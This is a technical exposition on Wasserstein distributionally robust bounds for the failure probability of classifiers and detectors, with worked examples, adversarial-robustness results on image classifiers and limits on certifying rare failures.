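In the ten test drives η is 2 metres, so the bound at δ = 1 is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while the true worst case is 0.28. The bound is too high because it assumes the opponent can cause each additional failure by shifting a drive 2 metres, but only one drive can be made to fail with so small a shift. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the formula is exact as long as δ is no larger than needed to make that first drive fail, which here is 0.2.

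So among classifiers that make equally few errors on the training sample, the one with the largest η has the lowest worst-case error probability when the radius is small enough. The usual robustness test, which counts the inputs within a fixed distance of an error, cannot be used to identify this classifier. For example, classifiers with η = 2 and η = 4 both score perfectly when that distance is 1.

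However, η is usually positive only because the sample has finitely many points. Ho-Nguyen and Wright restrict the result to distributions on finitely many points because under most continuous distributions inputs occur arbitrarily close to the boundary, so η is 0. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and failure occurs at 0 or below, the smallest of 10,000 samples is on average about 0.0001 from failure, so 1/η is around 10,000 and, with δ = 0.005, the bound is around 50. With ten times as many samples, the bound would be around 500, even though the input distribution is the same.

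### Computing the worst case in spite of the jump

The worst-case failure probability can still be computed even though the indicator jumps. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider a system that is safe as long as its state stays inside a polytope, a region with flat faces, such as a power grid in which every line has a load limit. They show that the worst-case probability of leaving the region can be found by solving a linear program when the distance is either the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates or the largest of them. They write the indicator as the maximum of several functions. One is 0 everywhere, and each of the others equals 1 beyond one face of the polytope and minus infinity elsewhere. Their general theorem requires these functions to be concave but does not require them to have a finite slope.

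They add that if δ is large enough to cover the sampling error with 95% confidence, the computed value is an upper limit on the true failure probability with the same confidence. This holds even if the engineer chose the boundary of the safe region after looking at the data.

The failure set of a neural network rarely has such a simple shape, so these programs do not apply to it directly. The results still show that the infinite value comes from the Lipschitz argument, since the probability it is supposed to bound never exceeds 1.

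### Three worked cases

For a nominal distribution that is not a finite list of points, *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) proves that the worst-case failure probability equals the nominal probability of an enlarged failure set. The enlarged set contains every input whose distance to failure is at most some threshold u, and δ determines u. Moving everything within u into F must use up exactly the budget:

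E_P[ d_F(X), counted only where d_F(X) ≤ u ] = δ.

If a positive share of the probability sits exactly at the threshold, the opponent moves only as much of it as the budget allows.

**All inputs at one distance from failure.** Suppose every test input lies at distance a from F. The opponent can move probability by an average distance of at most δ, so at most a share δ/a can reach F, and the worst-case failure probability is min(1, δ/a). This share shrinks as a grows, which Kuhn and colleagues give as the reason that distributions in the ball can put only little probability far away. In the earlier example, where every test drive had 150 metres of visibility, a is 100 metres, so a radius of one metre gives the 1% already found. The worst case here is proportional to δ, with finite slope 1/a, until it reaches 1.

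**All inputs on the boundary.** Suppose instead that the detector fails only when visibility is below 50 metres, and that every test drive took place at exactly 50 metres. The failure rate in testing is 0. Lowering the visibility on every drive by any amount, however small, makes every drive fail, so the worst-case failure probability is 1 for every δ above 0. The formula min(1, δ/a) also reaches 1 when a shrinks towards zero while δ stays fixed. This is the only case in which the worst-case probability itself jumps at δ = 0, so no bound that tends to P(F) as δ goes to 0 can be valid here.

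Let the inputs under P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with failure at 0 or below, so the failure rate under P is 0. An input x is at distance x from failure, so moving all inputs between 0 and u into F requires an average shift of u²/2 over all inputs. Setting this equal to δ gives u = √(2δ). Since the inputs are uniform, a share u of them lies below u, so the worst-case failure probability is √(2δ) until it reaches 1 at δ = 0.5. For δ = 0.005, an average shift of half a percent of the range, one input in ten can fail even though the tested failure rate was zero.

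The same numbers apply to the detector if visibility in the test drives was uniform between 50 and 250 metres. The range is then 200 metres, so 0.005 of it is one metre.

| Average shift allowed | Drives moved to 50 metres | Worst-case failure probability | Failure probability per metre of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | those below 70 metres | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 centimetre | those below 52 metres | 1% | 1 |
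| 0.1 millimetres | those below 50.2 metres | 0.1% | 10 |

In the first row, nine drives in ten stay the same and the rest move by 10 metres on average, so the average shift over all drives is one metre. The last column grows without limit as the shift gets smaller, so no bound of the form P(F) + Lδ holds with a finite L. Reducing the worst case by a factor of 10 requires a radius 100 times smaller, which is already a problem at these failure rates and a severe one at much lower rates.

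Under the Lipschitz bound, an average shift of one metre can raise the expected delay by at most 0.02 seconds. The opponent's Q reaches this limit, raising the average delay from 1.125 to 1.145 seconds, because all the drives it moves lose visibility at the full rate. An engineer who monitored only the average delay would see it rise by less than 2%, while the failure probability rose from zero to 10%.

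### Inputs that come in steps

The four-step argument needs safe inputs arbitrarily close to F. The common explanation for the bound's failure, that the indicator is discontinuous, is right for inputs that vary smoothly. But discontinuity is not quite the cause, because some kinds of input do not come arbitrarily close to one another.

Text is an example. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common distance between two sequences is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Two different sequences are at least one edit apart, so no sequence of inputs closes in on another, and every function of the input is continuous in the mathematical sense. The indicator changes by at most 1 over a distance of at least 1, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. It is exactly 1 if the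 model fails on some sequences and not on others, because one can turn a safe sequence into a failing one edit by edit, and one of those edits must cross into F. The Lipschitz bound is then valid and finite:

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + δ.

The bound becomes vacuous once the average shift δ is about one edit. Suppose the test prompts are 200 tokens long and turning them into real users' prompts takes 30 edits on average. The bound on the failure probability is then above 30. To keep the bound within one percentage point of the tested rate, δ must be at most 0.01, which allows one prompt in 100 to differ by one token, or one in 3,000 to differ by 30.

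A minimum distance to failure could tighten the bound. If every safe test prompt were at least five edits from any failing one, the bound would be P(F) + δ/5, which would still be vacuous for an average shift of 30 edits. Verifying that minimum would also be hard, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^33 ways to replace five tokens in a 200-token prompt, and insertions and deletions add more.

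Dividing the edit distance by the length n shrinks the radius but doesn't change the bound. For n = 200, the average shift of 30 edits becomes 0.15. But one edit now has length 1/200, so the indicator's Lipschitz constant is 200, and the bound is still 200 × 0.15 = 30.

Digital images are also discrete. If each colour value is one of 256 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some value. With the largest change in any value as the distance, the failure indicator therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 255. A radius of 8/255, a common choice in robustness tests, gives a bound of P(F) + 8. Rounding the pixel values makes the bound finite, but it is still uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

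The indicator's Lipschitz constant is also 1 on any space if the distance between any two different inputs is set to 1. Gao and Kleywegt note that W1 then equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Since F is such an event, Q(F) ≤ P(F) + δ follows. But every change then has size 1, however small. If a sensor that always showed 150 metres now always shows 150.001, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Gao and Kleywegt consider this distance suitable when the size of a change does not matter, and describe the resulting decisions as rather conservative.

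### Attacks on image classifiers

Le and colleagues used the nearest-first strategy against image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of neural networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the input. The standard test of such models is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run with a fixed limit δ on how far each image may move. It estimates the share of images whose distance to failure d_F is at most δ. In the uniform example, this share is 0.5% for δ = 0.005, one-twentieth of the 10% that an opponent can reach when only the average movement is limited.

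The attack by Le and colleagues first estimates each image's distance to failure. It takes steps in the direction that most increases the logit of a wrong class relative to the correct one until the classification changes, then searches along the last step for the point where the change occurs. To save time, it considers only the wrong classes with the highest logits, five for a data set with ten classes. An image that the model already misclassifies gets distance 0, and an image that never changes class gets an infinite distance and stays in place. The second stage moves the images in order of increasing distance until the budget runs out. If the remaining budget is too small to move all of the last image's probability, the attack moves only part of it.

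In the results below, the radius limits the largest change in any colour value, and every other column gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The second-order ball uses the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which gives long moves more weight. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Zekai Wang, Yuancheng Xu and their respective colleagues trained the two CIFAR-10 models, both 28-layer networks of a type called WRN-28-10.

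| Data set and model | Radius | No attack | AutoAttack | Second-order ball | First-order ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wang's WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 36.91 | 23.81 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu's WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | 93.69 | 63.89 | 46.04 | 36.27 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 46.46 | 32.90 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang's WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | 72.58 | 38.77 | 10.88 | 7.45 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 | 30.96 | 17.96 |

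Wang's CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about 8% of the images without an attack, 33% under AutoAttack and 76% under an attack that can use the whole first-order Wasserstein ball. The last attack turned 68.6% of the images from correct to incorrect, with movement limited to 8/255 averaged over all images. Because it left the other images unchanged, it could move these by 11.7/255 on average.

Much of the damage comes from the order in which the opponent uses the budget. Le and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that treats all images alike, leaving half of each image's probability in place and moving the other half by up to 16/255. Under this attack, Wang's model had an accuracy of 60.96%, only slightly below its result under AutoAttack. Using the same budget on the nearest images first reduced its accuracy to 23.81%.

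The ranking of the models changes as well. Wang's CIFAR-10 model does better than Xu's under AutoAttack and much worse on the first-order ball. Xu's model may have more images just inside 8/255 while its other images lie further from failure. Alternatively, Le and colleagues' attack may work less well on Xu's model and overestimate its distances to failure. The paper's table gives some support to the second explanation. When the attack was restricted to moves of at most 8/255, it came within 0.3 points of AutoAttack on Wang's model but stayed 2.5 points short on Xu's.

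An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. Each estimated distance is the length of a move that changes the classification, so the true distance to failure is at most the estimate and may be shorter. If a better search found shorter moves, the opponent could use the leftover budget to move more images. Wang's model therefore has a worst-case failure probability of at least 76% on this test set at radius 8/255. That figure may be too high, however, because the published pseudocode has no step that keeps colour values within their valid range. Unless the program itself includes one, some of the moved images may be invalid.

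An ordinary change of camera or lighting with the same average size would probably do far less harm, because it would not concentrate on the images closest to failure and move each one in its most damaging direction. But a guarantee for every Q within the radius must also cover the Q the opponent chooses. Subject to the doubt about colour values, no correct proof can guarantee a failure probability below 76% for this model at this radius, whatever loss or distance to failure it uses.

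## Surrogate losses that lie above the indicator

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. The Lipschitz bound can supply one if a Lipschitz function takes the place of the failure indicator. The replacement, φ, must be at least 1 on F and at least 0 everywhere else, so that it never lies below the indicator. If φ has Lipschitz constant λ, then for every Q within radius δ

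Q(F) ≤ E_Q[φ] ≤ E_P[φ] + λδ.

The left inequality holds because φ is at least as large as the failure indicator at every input, which makes φ a majorant of the indicator. The right inequality is the Lipschitz bound with φ as the loss. A surrogate loss is any continuous function that stands in for the indicator, and this argument works only for surrogates that are also majorants.

Engineers may already have a majorant. The pedestrian detector's delay is at least 3 seconds whenever it fails and is never negative, so the delay divided by 3 is at least 1 on F. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.02/3, or about 0.0067 per metre. If visibility in the test drives was uniform between 50 and 250 metres, the average delay is 1.125 seconds, and for δ = 1 metre the failure probability is at most

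1.125/3 + 0.0067 = 0.38.

Dividing by 3 uses Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches 3 is at most a third of its average. The average of any nonnegative harm score bounds the probability of failure in the same way. The bound of 38% is valid, but the true worst case is 10%. Most of the excess comes from drives in moderate haze, where a delay of one or two seconds counts as a third or two thirds of a failure.

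### The smallest surrogate with a given slope

How small can φ be if its Lipschitz constant is λ? Take any input x and any failing input y. The value of φ is at least 1 at y and can fall by at most λ per unit of distance on the way to x, so φ(x) ≥ 1 − λ × d(x, y). This is true for every y in F, however close to x, so φ(x) ≥ 1 − λ × d_F(x). Since φ cannot be negative either, it lies on or above

max(0, 1 − λ × d_F(x)).

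This function is the ramp loss. It equals 1 on F, falls in a straight line as the distance to failure grows, and reaches 0 at distance 1/λ. Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to failure by at most that much, so the ramp itself changes by at most λ per unit. It is therefore the smallest majorant with slope λ, and it gives the best bound for that slope:

Q(F) ≤ λδ + E_P[max(0, 1 − λ × d_F(X))].

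The transport term, λδ, accounts for the shift, and the average ramp counts safe test inputs near F as partial failures. A steeper ramp is narrower, so it counts fewer safe inputs, but it makes the transport term larger.

The earlier example, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, failure at 0 and δ = 0.005, shows the trade-off. The ramp is positive on a share 1/λ of the inputs and averages one half there, so its average over all inputs is 1/(2λ).

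| Slope λ | Distance at which the ramp reaches 0 | Transport term λδ | Average ramp | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.0025 |

The lowest bound, 0.10, is exactly the worst-case failure probability. For the detector, λ = 10 gives a ramp that falls from 1 at 50 metres to 0 at 70 metres, and the opponent in that example moved exactly the drives below 70 metres. Once the slope passes 10, a steeper ramp fits the indicator more closely but makes the bound worse. At λ = 200 the ramp is almost identical to the indicator, but the bound is vacuous.

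For the ten test drives, with δ = 1 metre and λ = 0.1 per metre, the ramp is 1 for the failed drive, 0.8 for the drive 2 metres from failure and 0 for the others. The bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, which is again the true worst case. With λ = 0.5 per metre, the ramp is 0 for every drive except the failed one, and the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. This is the bound P(F) + δ/η from the previous section, which is equivalent to using a ramp that ends at the nearest safe drive. For any finite sample, the best slope is either 0 or 1 divided by a safe drive's distance to failure, so a computer needs to check only those values.

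### Why the best ramp is exact

The match is no accident. Suppose the opponent uses up the radius δ exactly by moving every input within distance u into F, and choose λ = 1/u. The average ramp is then the probability of lying within u of F, minus λ times the average distance that the opponent moves the inputs, which is δ:

E_P[max(0, 1 − λ × d_F(X))] = P(d_F(X) ≤ u) − λδ.

Adding the transport term gives P(d_F(X) ≤ u), the share of inputs that the opponent turns into failures, so the bound equals what the attack achieves. This equality also holds when several inputs lie exactly at distance u and the opponent's transport budget is enough to move only some of them, as in the ten test drives.

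Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy prove the general statement in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. For any δ above zero, the worst-case failure probability equals the smallest value of the ramp bound over λ. This is the earlier general formula for the worst-case expected loss, with the failure indicator as the loss. Such an equality between a maximum and a minimum is called strong duality. Blanchet and Murthy's proof requires F to include its edge. Gao and Kleywegt independently proved a very similar result, and the two papers appeared within days of each other.

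Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, later found a much shorter argument. If Q1 lies within radius δ1 and Q2 within δ2, an equal mixture of the two lies within the average of δ1 and δ2, and its failure probability is the average of theirs. The graph of the worst-case failure probability against δ is therefore concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Each ramp gives a straight line on this graph, whose slope is λ and whose height at δ = 0 is the average of the ramp. Every such line lies on or above the curve, and at each δ > 0 one of them touches it. In the uniform example the curve is √(2δ), and its tangent at δ = 0.005 is 0.05 + 10δ. The best λ is thus the rate at which the worst case grows with the radius. The same ramp remains useful at other radii. At δ = 0.01, for example, it gives 0.15, and the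 true value is 0.141.

Zhang and colleagues prove the formula for any loss and any nominal distribution that meet a technical measurability condition. They add that it can fail at δ = 0. This happens in the earlier case where every test drive took place exactly on the boundary, since the tested failure rate is 0 but every ramp gives 1.

By strong duality, the Lipschitz method gives the exact worst case when it uses the right surrogate. A bound above the true worst case comes from a poor choice of surrogate or from incomplete knowledge of the distance to failure. Suppose an engineer can prove only that each distance is at least some value, and that value is half the true distance. The ramp built on the proved distances lies above the true ramp, so the bound is valid, and it equals the true worst case at twice the radius. Using the proved distances raises the bound from 0.28 to 0.32 for the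 ten drives and from 0.10 to 0.14 in the uniform example. Overestimated distances, which attacks can produce, put the ramp too low, so the bound may be false.

The formula also involves only P, so it can be estimated by averaging the ramp over test inputs, with no search over distributions. The ramp takes values between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 fresh test inputs and a slope chosen beforehand, the sampling allowance is again 0.012 at 95% confidence, and the bound in the uniform example becomes about 0.11.

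A surrogate need not even be continuous to give a valid bound, provided that it lies above the ramp. The function that equals 1 on every input within distance w of F and 0 elsewhere lies above the ramp of slope 1/w, so

Q(F) ≤ P(d_F(X) ≤ w) + δ/w.

An input that ends up in F either started within w of it or moved further than w, and at most a share δ/w of the probability can move that far. In the uniform example, the best w is about 0.07 and the bound is 0.14 instead of 0.10. This bound is looser, but it requires only the share of inputs within one fixed distance of F, which standard robustness tests estimate. Under AutoAttack, Wang's CIFAR-10 model fails on 33% of images when each can move by up to 8/255. If no other images lie that close to failure, an average shift of 0.8/255 can raise the failure probability to at most 33% + 10% = 43%. But for an average shift of 8/255, the same formula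 gives 133%.

### Common surrogates on ten test drives

In practice, people use surrogates that software already computes. Most depend on a score g, where g ≤ 0 means failure. For the detector, let g = (x − 50)/10, where x is the visibility in metres. Five of the ten drives have a score of 15, and the other five have scores of −1, 0.2, 1, 4 and 10.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − g), is the loss of the support vector machine, a classical method for separating two classes. It equals the ramp outside F but keeps rising inside F. Cross-entropy for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the correct logit minus the wrong one. At g = 0 it equals ln 2, or about 0.69, so it must be divided by ln 2 to be at least 1 on all of F. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^g) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. It equals one half at g = 0, so it lies below the indicator on part of F. Twice the sigmoid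 lies above the indicator everywhere.

| Surrogate | Steepest slope per metre | Average on the ten drives | Average plus slope × 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Twice the sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Hinge | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Delay divided by 3 | 0.0067 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 | 0.144 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.17 (not a bound) |

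The plain sigmoid gives 0.17, which is not a valid guarantee because the true worst case is 0.28. The opponent can move a drive to exactly 50 metres, where the sigmoid counts it as only half a failure. Treating a model's average stated probability of error as a smooth version of its failure rate is the same mistake.

The hinge exceeds the ramp here only because its loss on the failed drive at 40 metres is 2 rather than 1. If that drive had taken place at zero visibility, its hinge loss would be 6 and the hinge bound would be 0.78. Cross-entropy would give a vacuous bound of about 1. The ramp would still give 0.28, because its loss is never more than 1. Rescaling the score helps the hinge somewhat. A hinge that reaches 0 at 90 metres instead of 60 gives 0.32 for the original drives, which is the lowest bound that rescaling can achieve.

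### Low loss with a weak failure bound

A classifier can have a low average loss and make no mistakes on the test data, yet have a weak bound on its failure probability. If a two-class classifier has a logit gap of 1.5 in favor of the correct class on every test input, it makes no errors and its average cross-entropy is 0.20. Dividing this by ln 2 gives a failure bound of 0.29 even at δ = 0. With L = 5 and δ = 0.02, from the earlier worked example, the expected loss is at most about 0.30, but the failure bound is 0.43. To bring the bound below 1%, the expected cross-entropy under the shift would have to stay below 0.007.

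More classes make the problem worse. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, because some other class has a logit at least as high as the correct one, so the correct class gets at most half the probability. A correct answer's cross-entropy can approach the logarithm of the number of classes, when the correct logit is barely ahead of all the others. With 1,000 classes, that limit is 6.9, almost ten times ln 2, so a single correct answer can count as almost ten failures.

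Average loss can also rank models in the wrong order. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, compare the worst-case expected loss with the worst-case error probability for arbitrary classifiers, assuming that mass cannot change its label. They prove that the two always rank classifiers in the same order only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error indicator, plus a constant that may depend on the label. To see why, suppose that the loss for a correct answer is lower when the model is more confident. Then a model that is always confident but wrong on a small enough share of inputs has a lower average loss than one that is always right but never confident. A loss that never misranks models therefore cannot depend on confidence when the answer is correct, and a similar argument applies to wrong answers.

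Their second theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. For cross-entropy, hinge, logistic and several other losses, and for every positive radius, there are two classifiers such that one has a worst-case error probability of 0 and the other has one as close to 1 as desired, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss. A small construction with cross-entropy shows how this can happen. Let all inputs belong to one of two classes:

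- Model A gives every possible input a logit gap of 0.02 in favour of the correct class. Its cross-entropy is 0.683 everywhere, and no shift can make it fail.
- Model B gives both classes equal logits on 95% of the test inputs, which counts as an error, and is almost certain of the correct class on the other 5%. Its average cross-entropy is 0.95 × 0.693 = 0.658.

If the test inputs are so far apart that the opponent can change B's scores on only 1% of the probability mass, B's worst-case cross-entropy is at most 0.67. Someone who picks the model with the lower worst-case loss will choose B, which is wrong at least 95% of the time. Dividing the worst-case loss by ln 2 still gives a valid bound on each model's failure probability, but A's bound is 0.99 while its true failure probability is 0.

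Such constructions prove that misranking is possible but don't show how often it happens. Le and colleagues also looked for it in trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, comparing a reference network with eight others. On the ordinary test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference network under their attacks, for Wasserstein distances of every order they tried. They then used single images as the nominal distribution and found, for each pair of networks, an image on which the network with the lower loss was wrong and the other was right. These images are weak evidence about typical data because they were selected to produce the disagreement. The attacks also give only lower bounds on each network's worst case.

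The classical defence of surrogates is that, for a fixed distribution and a suitable surrogate, minimising the average loss also minimises the error rate, provided that training can choose among all possible scoring functions. This can fail when training is restricted to linear classifiers. Le and colleagues recall a result by Shai Ben-David and others that the linear classifier with the lowest convex surrogate loss can have an error rate close to 1 when another linear classifier has an error rate close to 0.

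### Training on the ramp loss

Since the best ramp gives the exact worst case, training could minimise the ramp bound directly. Ho-Nguyen and Wright worked this out for linear classifiers. Write y = 1 or −1 for the two labels, w for the weight vector and b for the constant, so that an input's score is y(w·x + b). By the earlier formula, its distance to failure is the score divided by the length of w (or 0 if the score is negative). Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no classification, so one can scale them until the length of w equals the slope λ. Then λ × d_F(x) is just the score, and the worst-case error probability of the best classifier is the smallest value, over all w and b, of

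δ × (length of w) + average of ramp(y(w·x + b)),

where ramp(s) is 1 for s ≤ 0, 1 − s for s between 0 and 1, and 0 above that. A single weight vector thus determines both the classifier and the slope of its ramp. For the detector, the score g = 0.1x − 5 already has the best scale, because its weight is 0.1.

Replacing the ramp with the hinge gives the usual training objective of the support vector machine, with the same penalty on the weights. The hinge is convex, so this objective equals the worst-case expected hinge loss, by the exactness result for convex losses. Researchers studied the hinge version before the ramp version. For example, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) computed a classifier's worst-case hinge loss at six radii from 0 to 1, with free label changes and with fixed labels, and displayed the most harmful images. The objective is also an upper bound on the worst-case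 error probability, since the hinge lies above the ramp, but a few badly misclassified inputs can dominate it.

The ramp's drawback is that it is not convex. It equals 1 at a score of −1 and 0 at a score of 1, so a convex function with these values would be at most 0.5 at a score of 0, where the ramp equals 1. Training can therefore get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global minimum. The ramp is also flat for inputs far on the wrong side of the boundary, so their gradient is zero and they do not help move the boundary. Solvers for mixed-integer programs, which combine yes-or-no choices with continuous variables, can find the global minimum, but they do not scale well to large training sets.

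Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smoothed the corners of the ramp and used a standard descent method. They penalized the square of the length of w rather than the length itself, which gives matching local solutions if the penalty's strength is chosen suitably. They tested the method on artificial data from two normal distributions and a Laplace distribution, with labels set by the sign of the first coordinate. They trained from 20 random starting points on each of ten data sets and looked for the sample size at which all 20 runs reached the same solution in every data set. This took 800 to 1,600 examples in five dimensions and 6,400 to 12,800 in forty. The required size grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, so the lack of convexity caused little difficulty for data of this kind.

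In a second experiment they corrupted the training labels. With ten dimensions and 10,000 training examples, they selected 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples, changed the label of those with a positive first coordinate, and moved these further from the boundary. This altered about 5%, 10% or 15% of the data. They then measured the error on 100,000 uncorrupted test inputs, averaged over 20 repetitions. It rose sharply with the corruption for classifiers trained on the hinge loss, but changed much less for those trained on the ramp loss.

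They also compared the average distance to failure among the inputs closest to failure. Multiplying this average by the share of inputs it covers gives the radius that a tolerated failure probability allows, as in the reverse calculation for the ten test drives. For every share, the ramp classifier's average was at least as large as the hinge classifier's, so it could tolerate at least as large a shift at every failure level. However, the design favours the ramp, because pushing mislabelled examples further from the boundary increases their hinge loss without limit, while the ramp loss of each is at most 1. The labels also came from a linear rule, which the classifiers could in principle reproduce exactly.

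Motivated by these results, they proved that the ramp objective's only stationary point is its global minimum when the input distribution is the same in every direction around zero and a plane through zero separates the classes. The proof leaves out the constant b. They also give an informal argument for random label errors. If each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, the objective is a weighted average of the objectives for the correct plane and its reverse, with more weight on the correct plane.

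Later work on training has often kept a convex surrogate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel, 2024) uses a multiclass version of the hinge, partly because robust methods that train one classifier per class often struggle when some classes are rare. The paper proves that a Lipschitz function bounds this loss from above and turns the worst-case training problem into a tractable convex one. The loss is at least 1 whenever a wrong class scores as high as the correct one, so its worst-case average also bounds the error probability from above, as loosely as the hinge does.

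Ho-Nguyen and Wright's reformulation does not carry over to neural networks, which lack a formula for the distance to failure. For testing these networks, Le and colleagues recommend using a surrogate only to search for nearby failures, as their attack does, and not to decide which inputs the opponent should move. They cite a finding by Alexander Robey and colleagues that shows the risk of relying on the surrogate alone. The permitted change that raises an input's cross-entropy the most may not cause an error, even when another permitted change would.

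## How rare a failure can be certified

The best ramp gives the exact worst-case failure probability, so no other surrogate can give a lower valid bound. Certifying fewer than one failure in a million therefore requires the worst-case probability itself to be that small. This probability depends on the radius δ and on how far the inputs lie from failure, and for rare failures they would have to lie farther away than most input spaces allow.

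### A floor under every bound

Suppose the model fails on at least one possible input and no input is further than D from F. An opponent can move any share δ/D of the probability into F. Each piece moves at most D, so the average movement over all inputs is at most (δ/D) × D = δ. The resulting Q is within the radius and has a failure rate of at least δ/D. Any valid bound over the whole ball must therefore be at least δ/D, even if the failure rate under P is zero.

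Two 32-by-32 colour images with values between 0 and 1 are at most √3,072, or about 55.4, apart in Euclidean distance, so D is at most 55.4. A common radius in robustness tests with this distance is 36/255, or about 0.14. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, a change of that size moves each one by about two thirds of one of the 255 steps in which image files store colour. Nobody would see the difference, yet no failure rate below 0.14/55.4, or about 0.25%, can be guaranteed at this radius. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million needs δ below about 0.000055, and changing a single colour value by one step in one image out of 70 is already a larger shift.

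For ordinary photographs the floor is higher, because some failures are much closer than 55.4. A classifier assigns a uniformly grey picture to one class, so it misclassifies any photograph of another class that has been faded to grey. If the numbers in a photograph differ from mid-grey by about 0.25, fading it completely moves it 0.25 × 55.4, or about 13.9. A radius of 36/255, about 0.14, therefore allows a share of 0.14/13.9, or about 1%, of the photographs to be faded completely. No classifier can then have a worst-case failure probability below about 1% at that radius.

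The floor can also be far below the true worst case. If visibility in the pedestrian detector's test drives is uniform between 50 and 250 metres, D is 200 metres, and a one-in-a-million guarantee is compatible with the floor for δ up to 0.2 millimetres. But many of those drives are close to failure, and the exact formula from the uniform example, √(2δ/200) with δ in metres, gives a worst case of 0.14% at δ = 0.2 millimetres. A worst case of one in a million would require δ to be 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom.

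### The average distance of the nearest inputs

Earlier, the distances of the ten test drives gave the largest radius that a tolerated failure probability allows. That calculation is a case of an exact condition from chance-constrained optimisation, which looks for the cheapest decision that keeps the probability of breaking a constraint at or below a tolerated level ε. Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, proves the condition for a P made of finitely many samples, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright extend it to any P. The worst-case failure probability is at most ε exactly when

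average distance to failure of the ε-share of inputs nearest to F ≥ δ/ε.

This average is the conditional value at risk of the distance to failure. The condition follows from the ramp formula:

1. The worst case is at most ε when some slope λ gives λδ + E_P[max(0, 1 − λ × d_F(X))] ≤ ε.
2. Let t = 1/λ, the distance at which the ramp reaches 0, and multiply both sides by t. This gives δ + E_P[max(0, t − d_F(X))] ≤ εt.
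3. Rearranging gives δ/ε ≤ t − E_P[max(0, t − d_F(X))]/ε.
4. The right side is largest when exactly a share ε of the inputs lies within t of F. It then equals t minus the average amount by which those inputs fall short of t, which is their average distance to failure.

For δ = 0.01 and a tolerated failure probability of 1%, the 1% of inputs closest to failure must be an average distance of 1 from it. For a tolerated probability of one in a million, the closest millionth must be an average distance of 10,000 away. The small images are at most 55.4 apart, so no classifier of them that ever fails can meet this requirement. For the detector with δ = 1 metre, the millionth of drives closest to failure would need an average visibility of about 1,000 kilometres, more than even perfectly clean air allows.

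Xie also gives a simpler sufficient condition and a simpler necessary one. The guarantee holds if every test input is at least δ/ε from failure, and it cannot hold if more than a share ε of them are closer than that. The necessary condition is equivalent to passing a standard robustness test in which every input may move up to δ/ε and at most a share ε may fail. Certifying a 1% failure rate on the first-order ball of radius 36/255 therefore requires passing the standard test at a radius of about 14, a hundred times larger. At that radius, the test allows the fading to grey described above.

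The condition also concerns a part of P that tests rarely reach. Ten thousand test drives have only about a 1% chance of including a drive from the nearest millionth. Even without any shift, it takes about three million drives without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, point out that N samples cannot identify a decision with a failure rate below 1/N without assumptions about the distribution. When they simulated a transport network using 1,000 samples, solutions fitted directly to the samples never achieved a failure rate below about one in a thousand, however strict the target.

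### A rare failure in the tail

The difficulty arises even when few inputs lie near the edge of F, as an example with a thin tail shows. Suppose the demand on a power supplier has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the probability that demand exceeds x is e^(−x). The supplier has a capacity of 13.8 (more exactly 13.8155), so demand exceeds it with probability one in a million.

Let δ = 0.01, one percent of the mean. The opponent takes every demand within some distance u below the capacity and raises it to the capacity. The probability density at a distance s below the capacity is e^s millionths, so the required budget is (u − 1)e^u + 1 millionths. Setting this equal to 10,000 millionths gives u = 7.36, and the worst-case failure probability is e^7.36, or about 1,570 in a million. The opponent raises only one demand in 636, by 6.4 on average.

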